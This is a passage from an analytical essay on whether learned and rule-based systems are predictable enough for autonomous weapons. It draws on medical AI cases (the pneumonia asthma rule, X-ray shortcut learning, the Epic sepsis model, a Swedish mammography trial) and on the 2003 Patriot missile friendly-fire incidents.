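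The researchers didn't abandon the network altogether, and the 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, estimates what would happen if hospitals followed it. The potential savings were large, because an inpatient case cost about $7,500 in 1994 and an outpatient case at most $421. Of 686 test patients, the network would have sent 394 home, of whom five (1.3%) had dire outcomes. Doctors had treated 280 at home, of whom five (1.8%) had dire outcomes. The lower rate doesn't establish that the network is as safe as the doctors, because at least 114 of its 394 patients had in fact been in hospital, and hospital care may be the reason they did well. Cooper and colleagues called these results preliminary.

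### A model that doctors can read and edit

The additive model of 2015 was an attempt to get the network's accuracy without its opacity. It has a separate graph for each finding, showing how much that finding adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk. Logistic regression allows only a straight line for each finding, but these graphs can take any shape that fits the data. The most accurate version also had ten graphs for pairs of findings, such as age and cancer. The model adds up the values from all the graphs:

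ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, *b* is a baseline, each *x* is a finding and each *f* is its graph. A probability of 10% corresponds to a total of about −2.2. In the invented example, asthma contributes about −0.75, which brings the total to −2.95 and the probability to 5%. A doctor who sees from the graph that asthma lowers the predicted risk can set the graph to zero, which raises the prediction back to 10%. The rest of the model can stay as it is, because the values on each graph average zero across the training patients.

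But 10% is still too low for an asthma patient who gets no intensive care, whose risk in the example is 20%. The asthma graph would have to add about 0.8 to reach 20%. If nearly all the asthma patients in the records got intensive care, this number can't be estimated from the records, so a doctor has to estimate it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing additive models, removes the asthma effect and calls this a conservative edit, because one might argue that asthma should raise the risk.

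Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, advises developers to keep findings like asthma in the model rather than delete them from the data and retrain. Other findings, such as wheezing, partly reveal who has asthma, so a retrained model could spread the same error across several graphs, where it would be harder to notice.

Caruana and colleagues warn that the pneumonia model's graphs show correlations and not causes, so a doctor can read a graph without knowing what caused its shape. Risk appears to fall after the age of 100, probably because there were so few patients that old. Patients whose blood urea wasn't measured also get a lower risk. Doctors probably don't order the test for people who look healthy, so a missing result partly reflects their judgement.

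### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The asthma rule was caught because doctors could see it, but people don't always see what a model relies on, or use that information well. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested this by deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed these results to graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. The military ethicist French writes in *War and Technology* that far too many of the students trusted the classifier until they learned what it was relying on. French sees the same danger in classifiers that identify threats, since an apparently accurate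 result may rest on something irrelevant.

This was an easy test for explanations, because the snow is obvious once somebody points to it. Studies of clinicians on harder tasks have had mixed results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites work by Senoner and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they had the maps. But the article accepts that such explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations like the one in the husky experiment. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, explanations did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on a model's estimates.

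Explanations may also fail to prevent automation bias. Ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* judged whether patients needed to go into hospital, the same kind of decision as in the pneumonia project. They agreed with the system 86% of the time on average, and relied on it too much even when it was wrong. The more experienced clinicians followed it more often. French reports a study in which senior doctors instead trusted their own judgement and junior ones deferred to the machine, so it isn't clear that experience protects against this bias.

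*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the differences. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that all three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what readers could already work out. The asthma rule was similarly useful because it gave the doctors new information about the model, and they had the medical knowledge to see why it mattered.

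Whether explanations help also depends on the conditions of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice, but it also links over-reliance to reassuring explanations and time pressure. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that clinicians' prior attitudes and the system's correctness had more consistent effects than explainability did. An operator with a few seconds to approve a target is under much more time pressure than most clinicians. Explanations therefore seem likely to help more when reviewers study a model before it is used, as the Pittsburgh doctors did, than when operators see them during an attack.

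### What carries over to weapons

Past decisions could skew the predictions of a targeting model trained on past strikes in much the same way. Suppose an air force trains a model to predict how many civilians a strike will kill. Its past strikes near markets killed very few, because commanders watched each market for days and then attacked at night with small bombs. If the training data leave out these precautions, the model will rate markets as safe places to strike. A commander who trusts the forecast and attacks at noon could kill dozens of people, even though the model did very well on the air force's records.

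The labels could cause a different problem. If they show which people analysts approved as targets, the model learns to predict approval, including the analysts' mistakes, rather than whether somebody is a fighter. This could affect any system that learns from an army's own files, such as Israel's Lavender, which reportedly scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants. The analysts' choice of whom to watch would also affect the data, like the doctors' choice of whom to test.

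Even a perfectly accurate classifier may not settle whether to fire. French describes how Michael Campbell, an American colonel in Somalia in 1992, refused to fire on three enemy tanks even as their turrets turned towards his troops. The hatches then opened, and children who had been playing inside climbed out. A classifier that labelled these objects as tanks would have been right, but Campbell had to decide whether to destroy them.

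The pneumonia case is much weaker evidence that learned systems are erratic. The asthma rule was technically predictable, in Holland Michel's terms, because it would have given the same answer about the same patient every time, and anyone who had read it could have predicted whom it would harm. Opacity didn't cause the error either, since two of the models that learned it were readable, and someone comparing death rates by hand could have reached the same conclusion. Opacity matters because it can keep an error like this hidden. The case also gives little support to premise 2, which is about war presenting a system with unfamiliar conditions. The harm would have come from doctors changing the treatment because of the model, even if the patients and their illnesses had stayed the same.

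A consistent error is easier to correct than an erratic one once somebody has found it, but until then it affects the same kind of person every time. Such an error may be harder to find in a weapon than it was in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia records had 46 named findings, so a reviewer could look at the graph for asthma and set it to zero, but a recogniser that works from pixels has no such graph. The doctors also knew from other experience that asthma was dangerous. Armies often want a targeting model because they don't know who the fighters are, so their reviewers may have much less independent knowledge to check it against.

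## X-ray and sepsis systems in new hospitals, and how medicine tests what it cannot explain

Some medical systems did well on data like their developers' own but worse elsewhere. These failures are closer to premise 2 than the asthma error was.

### Pneumonia detectors in a second hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect signs of pneumonia. They then measured each model's AUC, the ranking score that the Pittsburgh researchers had also used, on images that were new to the models. None of these models had trained on images from Indiana.

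| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Both also scored lower in Indiana than where they had trained, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so those differences could be chance. The network trained on both hospitals seemed far better when tested on images from those hospitals, scoring 0.931, but it scored 0.815 in Indiana. Pooling the data had made the internal test too optimistic, but it hadn't damaged the network, which still had the best Indiana score of the three.

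The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted pneumonia as present even if a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

About 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other images did. Consider a program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly whenever the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens in 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the program guesses correctly half the time. Its total score is therefore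 about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program and measured 0.861.

A network can use this trick only if it can identify the hospital from the image. The researchers trained another network to do this, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, perhaps because hospitals scan or compress images differently.

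Another network identified whether X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, without a mistake in 6,254 images. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one stored its pictures with the colours inverted.

None of this proves that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, so Zech and colleagues also built artificial datasets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is good evidence that the networks relied on the hospital, because the datasets differed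 only in how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia.

### Learned shortcuts and distribution shift

A learned shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but has little to do with what the developers want the system to recognise. The metal token and the snow behind the wolves in the husky experiment are both examples.

Using a shortcut can be rational. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has a disease are the odds before looking at the image, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. Those starting odds for pneumonia are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. If a shadow on the lung is three times as common with pneumonia as without it, a patient with that shadow has a 61% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 3.5% at NIH. A network that takes the hospital into account therefore predicts better at these two hospitals. But pneumonia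 was about as rare in Indiana as at NIH, so the network would score an Indiana image far too high if it happened to resemble Mount Sinai's.

Moving the network to Indiana is a distribution shift, because the mix of images and diagnoses there differs from the training data. A shift doesn't always cause errors. The network trained on data with equal pneumonia rates across hospitals did about as well in Indiana as on its own hospitals' images, although the Indiana patients and scanners were just as new to it. Errors occur when a correlation that the network relies on no longer holds after the shift. It is hard to predict which shifts will cause this without knowing what the network has learned.

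The asthma pattern came from treatment, so tests in other hospitals that treated patients the same way would not have exposed it. Zech and colleagues discuss a similar danger with X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube is much easier to see than the collapse, so a network may learn to detect tubes instead. It could then score well in every hospital and still miss the emergency patients who need the diagnosis because they have a collapsed lung but no tube yet.

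An army could easily create a shortcut of its own. Suppose it trains a recogniser on drone pictures of enemy vehicles and internet pictures of civilian ones. The recogniser can then separate the two by whether a picture looks as if it came from a drone. It will do extremely well on held-out pictures from the same collection, but over a battlefield every picture comes from a drone, so it may label every car an enemy vehicle.

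Later X-ray systems have had mixed results on new patients. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network for detecting COVID-19 whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, which covered almost another year of the pandemic. The pneumonia network in *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* scored 0.995 on its first group of patients and 0.984 on a second. Failure in new conditions is common enough that developers have to test for it, but it isn't inevitable.

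### The Epic sepsis model

The other well-known failure is a model for predicting sepsis, which hundreds of American hospitals were already using when researchers published an independent test of it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in hospital has it. The model came from Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, and scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers measured 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

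The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert is most useful when doctors have been slow to act, but of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Singh's explanation concerns the labels more than a move to a new hospital. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, a shortcut much like the chest tube. The Michigan team removed the scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by Epic's own definition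 of sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version of the sepsis model as a regression with fixed weights, one of the easier kinds of model to interpret, although the case is sometimes told as a story about black boxes. Outsiders had trouble checking the model because it was a commercial secret, and armies have even stronger reasons for secrecy.

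*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site.

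The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still differed a lot between health systems. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. All four health systems had tuned the model first, and Wong and colleagues could not tell how well it works without tuning. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

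Local tuning seems to have helped, but it requires records of local patients with known outcomes. A weapon's firing threshold could need the same kind of local adjustment as a hospital system's alert threshold. An army would then need labelled data from the war it is about to fight, and more whenever the front moved or the enemy changed its equipment.

### London's case for testing over explanation

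Researchers discovered both failures by comparing a system's output with the patients' actual conditions. They could see that its score had dropped without needing to understand the network. The philosopher Alex John London, of Carnegie Mellon University, argues that medicine should judge opaque systems in general this way, because it already judges treatments this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

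London adds that convincing explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory to be false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting more cancer than the comparison group.

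London calls a general preference for readable systems a "lethal prejudice", because it leads to more deaths when an opaque system is more accurate. The Pittsburgh team gave up its network because of the asthma rule, but London concludes from that case that nobody should use a model for a decision on which it hasn't been tested. In London's view, regulators should approve each system for a particular task, after developers have looked for the conditions in which it fails and compared it with ordinary care in a trial. Checks should then continue for as long as doctors use it.

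In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend readable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". Sparrow is the philosopher who wrote *Killer Robots*. They argue partly that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, and that an accurate system does patients no good if doctors ignore it. This argument is weaker for an autonomous weapon, which attacks without anyone having to accept its output.

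London's argument seriously challenges the case for prohibition, because it separates predicting what a system will do from explaining why it does it. Even if nobody can state the rule a learned system applies, as Premise 1 holds, a user can forecast the system's effects fairly well if a good trial shows that it makes one error in a thousand cases, as a doctor can with lithium. The Lieber Institute lists among its unresolved legal questions whether good test results can stand in for an explanation of a weapon's behaviour.

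### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of what London recommends is probably MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to one of two methods of reading their breast X-rays. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara is a neural network, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that it is approved in the United States and Europe.

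The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand that the new method would pass if they could rule out its being more than 20% worse. It passed narrowly, since the upper limit of 1.18 meant it could be up to 18% worse.

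ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction in later cancers. That is too strong, since a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also points out that the reduction was not statistically significant.

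The evidence that the software helped find cancers is better. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with the software and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with the software.

But finding 76 more cancers at screening led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused illness. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

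The trial reached these results without anyone having to explain Transpara's scores. But the results come from one country, with one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the trial used version 1.7 of the software, and the newer version 2.1 gives the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version is probably an improvement, but the trial did not test it.

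At least one radiologist also read every image, so the trial tested advice to doctors and a way of dividing up their work. Medicine has much less experience with software that acts alone. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found that almost none tested semi-autonomous systems. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports that US regulators have not cleared any service in which AI prescribes drugs autonomously. Someone who cites medicine in favour of autonomous weapons is therefore citing a field that has mostly kept a person between the software and the patient.

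### What medical trials have that weapons lack

Trials work in medicine because of conditions that have little to do with the software.

| Condition | Mammography trial | Learned weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People learn the outcome | Two years of follow-up showed which women had cancer | Often nobody establishes who died in a strike, or whether they were fighters |
| Cases repeat | Over 100,000 similar examinations | Terrain, equipment and tactics change during a war |
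| There is a fair comparison | Chance decided how radiologists read each woman's images | Commanders can hardly assign real attacks at random |
| An outside body approves the product | Medical regulators, separate from the maker and the hospital | Usually the state that wants the weapon |
| People can correct errors | Further tests follow a false alarm | Nobody can undo an attack |
| Nobody tries to cause errors | Tumours don't study the software | The enemy does |

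Trials could be quite informative for a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles, because its crew usually finds out whether it hit and a test range can reproduce the task many times. They would be far less informative for a drone that looks for fighters in a town, since the army may never learn whether the dead were fighters. An army that controls the ground and wants to know could learn more by keeping video and investigating strikes afterwards.

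The opponent is harder to deal with. A trial measures an average error rate, which depends on how often each situation comes up:

average error = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

Each *w* is the share of cases in which a situation occurs, and each *e* is the error rate in that situation. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object in 0.5% of ordinary cases but in 60% of cases where an old truck has a plywood turret. If such trucks make up 1% of the tests, the measured error rate is 1.1%. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and puts turrets on half the trucks, the error rate rises to about 30%, even though the software and each *e* are unchanged.

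A new hospital also changes the shares, but by accident, and a local test can then measure the new average. An enemy changes them on purpose and can do so again after every test. The closest medical parallel is bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Doctors handle this by monitoring resistance continuously, which they can do only because they see which patients recover.

### Proposals to approve weapons in stages

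*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) adapts the drug model to one kind of autonomous machine, the self-driving vehicle. Under its proposal, the regulator approves a vehicle only for specified driving conditions. A truck approved for a few fixed routes needs new approval before it can drive to any address in a city. Developers first use simulations and closed tracks to find out when the vehicle fails. They then test it on easy real roads, move gradually to harder ones, and finally measure its reliability in ordinary traffic while engineers supervise. The regulator can demand all the data and order changes after approval.

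London and Danks admit that this means experimenting on other road users who, unlike patients in a drug trial, haven't consented. They think the experiment is acceptable if a regulator has the power to stop it. The problem is much worse for weapons, because the civilians who bear the risk usually live in another country and have no regulator acting for them.

Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, similarly propose testing weapons throughout their life and introducing them gradually, within clearly defined limits on their use. Unlike London, they also ask for "appropriate explainability".

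Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor, goes further towards licensing in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She opposes a ban and wants "meaningful human certification" instead. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove that a weapon that picks out moving or unexpected targets is significantly better than people in similar circumstances. American manufacturers would also lose their protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

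Comparing weapons with people is fair, because people make terrible mistakes. In 1994 American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Cummings argues that if a weapon could be shown to do better than people, commanders would be obliged to use it. She thinks Tomahawk cruise missiles, which navigate without machine learning, already meet this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets.

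In 2019 Cummings did not think any learned system met the standard for moving targets. One of her examples was a recogniser that identified a school bus when it was upright but not when it was on its side, as vehicles on battlefields often are. Recognisers have become much better since then, so that example may be out of date. But Cummings also wrote that engineers didn't know how to test such systems for errors in unforeseen conditions. Until they do, a licensing scheme that puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer would largely amount to a ban on these weapons, if the licensing body was willing to refuse licences.

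## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, where no learning was involved

Weapons that follow written rules also make fatal mistakes, even though engineers can read the rules as well as test them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. A third jet fired on a Patriot radar.

A Patriot's computer compares the flight path of each object on its radar with criteria that programmers wrote. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the early 1970s.

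### The three incidents

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have answered with a code, but got no reply. The jet's IFF had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

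The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see which aircraft were flying in the wider area. They also lacked the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited.

On 24 March, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot had been mistaken for an enemy system, but its summary doesn't include how the Patriot had classified the jet. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, reported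 that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, which would mean nobody was watching the screen.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. There are two accounts of why. In the official one, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises, a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which agreed. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

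In Hawley's account, the radar had picked up electromagnetic interference and registered a ballistic missile that didn't exist. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, and Hawley thinks it found White's jet because there was no other target in its search.

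### Four thousand friends for every enemy

Almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though its counts of 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles engaged by Patriots give about 4,600 to 1. Iraq fired at least 23 missiles in all, according to the Arms Control Association, which would make the ratio about 1,800 to 1. The Board's count seems more relevant because its nine missiles were the ones that threatened areas the Patriots were defending.

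This makes even accurate software unreliable when it raises an alarm. Suppose it recognises every real missile but wrongly identifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. At 4,000 to 1, there are four false alarms for every real missile, so an alarm is right only about one time in five. This is the base-rate problem. In general:

share of alarms that are right = *d* / (*d* + *Rf*)

Here *d* is the share of real missiles the software recognises, *R* is the number of friendly flights per missile, and *f* is the share of friendly flights it misidentifies. With the Board's 41,000 flights and nine missiles, and *d* = 1, the results are:

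| Friendly flights misidentified | False alarms in the war | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

The third row matches the Patriots' actual firings, nine at real missiles and two at friendly aircraft. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that Army investigators found it unacceptable that 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft. The same two errors amount to one in 20,500 flights, which sounds excellent. The rate per observation is lower still, because many batteries could observe the same aircraft. The Board estimated that these observations could have numbered in the millions.

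The table counts alarms, though, and crews may have seen false ones without firing. An embedded reporter's account, carried in The Register (2004), describes false targets on crews' screens and a technician from the manufacturer running in shouting "Don't shoot!" If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the alarm in that case didn't come from a friendly aircraft, and having fewer aircraft in the sky would not have prevented it.

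The odds were worse for targets classified as anti-radiation missiles, as the Tornado was when it was shot down and its crew killed. None of the Patriots' successes came from this category, since all nine real targets were ballistic missiles. The British inquiry found that the programmers had used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have used narrower ones based on what Iraq was known to have. With Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason to fire at any aircraft, as the physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, but the crews didn't believe they were firing at aircraft.

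### Why the operators made so little difference

An operator who must approve each shot could in principle reject the false alarms. But if there are four false alarms for every real missile, operators who approve every shot at a real missile would also need to reject 97% of the false alarms for 90% of their shots to be at real missiles. If they reject only 10% of the false alarms, 22% of their shots would be at real missiles, hardly better than the 20% with no operator.

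Automation bias made it hard for Patriot crews to do this. Scharre quotes Army researchers who described the crews' attitude as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The British inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training hadn't focused on false alarms. The Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

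Better training would not remove the difficulty. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of supervision. They lose track of the situation while the machine does the work, then have to understand it all at once. He thinks ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to take a direct part in.

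The Tornado's crew died even though the operators had a minute to decide and had to approve the shot. Apart from the missing IFF reply, almost everything the operators knew about the object came from the system they were supposed to be checking. They also had reason to trust it, because a real anti-radiation missile could kill them while they waited to be sure.

Adding more people didn't help in the F/A-18 case. According to the official account, the operators treated correlated errors as independent confirmation. If two radars each report a false missile once in 1,000 observations, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong at the same time only once in a million. But if the same interference affects both radars, the second report adds very little evidence.

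An Army board wanted the officer in charge reprimanded for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command disciplined no one. The problem of finding someone to blame, which Sparrow and Scherer raised about autonomous weapons, arose here without any learned software.

### Normal accidents

Scharre explains the shootdowns with a theory from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't anticipate. If the system is also tightly coupled, a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone has time to understand it. Perrow argues that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, and in that sense normal.

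His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency cooling should have taken over, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck valve.

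The Tornado was lost in a similar way. Scharre notes that the broad criteria, the failed IFF and the trusting crew would each have been manageable alone, and the British inquiry lists eight contributory factors. If Hawley's account is correct, the F/A-18 is an even better example, because a safety measure contributed to the accident. Putting the launchers on standby was meant to prevent another mistaken shot, but because the system was in automatic mode, the order to make them ready caused it to fire.

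The theory that accidents are inevitable doesn't predict how often they will happen. If the chance of a fatal error in one encounter is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million and two million encounters, this is 86%. For any *p* above zero, it approaches 100% as *n* grows, so an accident is eventually close to certain whether accidents happen once a week or once a century. Armies can also reduce *n*, for example with the safe return corridors for aircraft that the Board recommended. Hawley adds that some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarine crews, manage complex systems with very few accidents, although he doesn't think Patriot units are among them.

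There had been some warning of the shootdowns. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the IFF problem, which had appeared in many exercises. Scharre notes that Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley thinks researchers are good at predicting what kinds of errors people and automated systems will make together, but very bad at predicting how many or when.

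### What learning would have added

The Patriot is a counterexample to the idea that weapons are unpredictable because they learn. A treaty that prohibited only learned targeting would not have covered it, while limits on automatic mode might have saved White. The case supports premise 2, about unfamiliar conditions, without relying on premise 1. The Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the crews in Iraq faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft. The Tornado shootdown also weakens the contrast in premise 3, because there was a person between the error and the attack who didn't stop it.

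Learning would still have made the error harder to predict and correct. The British investigators could see that the Tornado's descent matched the written criteria and say what to change. Before the war, an engineer could have worked out which ordinary landing approaches would look like a missile. A trained classifier has no such list, so its developers could only retrain it on Tornado landings and test it again.

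For 99% of alarms to be right at the Board's ratio, the software could misidentify only about one friendly flight in 450,000. By the rule of thumb for error-free trials, those tests would have to cover about 1.35 million flights without an error to show this with 95% confidence. That is 33 times as many flights as the coalition flew in the war. Engineers don't have to rely on tests alone when the software follows written rules.

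Although the Patriot's rules were readable, investigators never established why the missile hit White's jet, according to Scharre. A classifier trained on thousands of real landings might well have recognised the Tornado, which the hand-written criteria failed to do. Learning makes errors harder to find and rule out in advance, but it doesn't necessarily make them more common.

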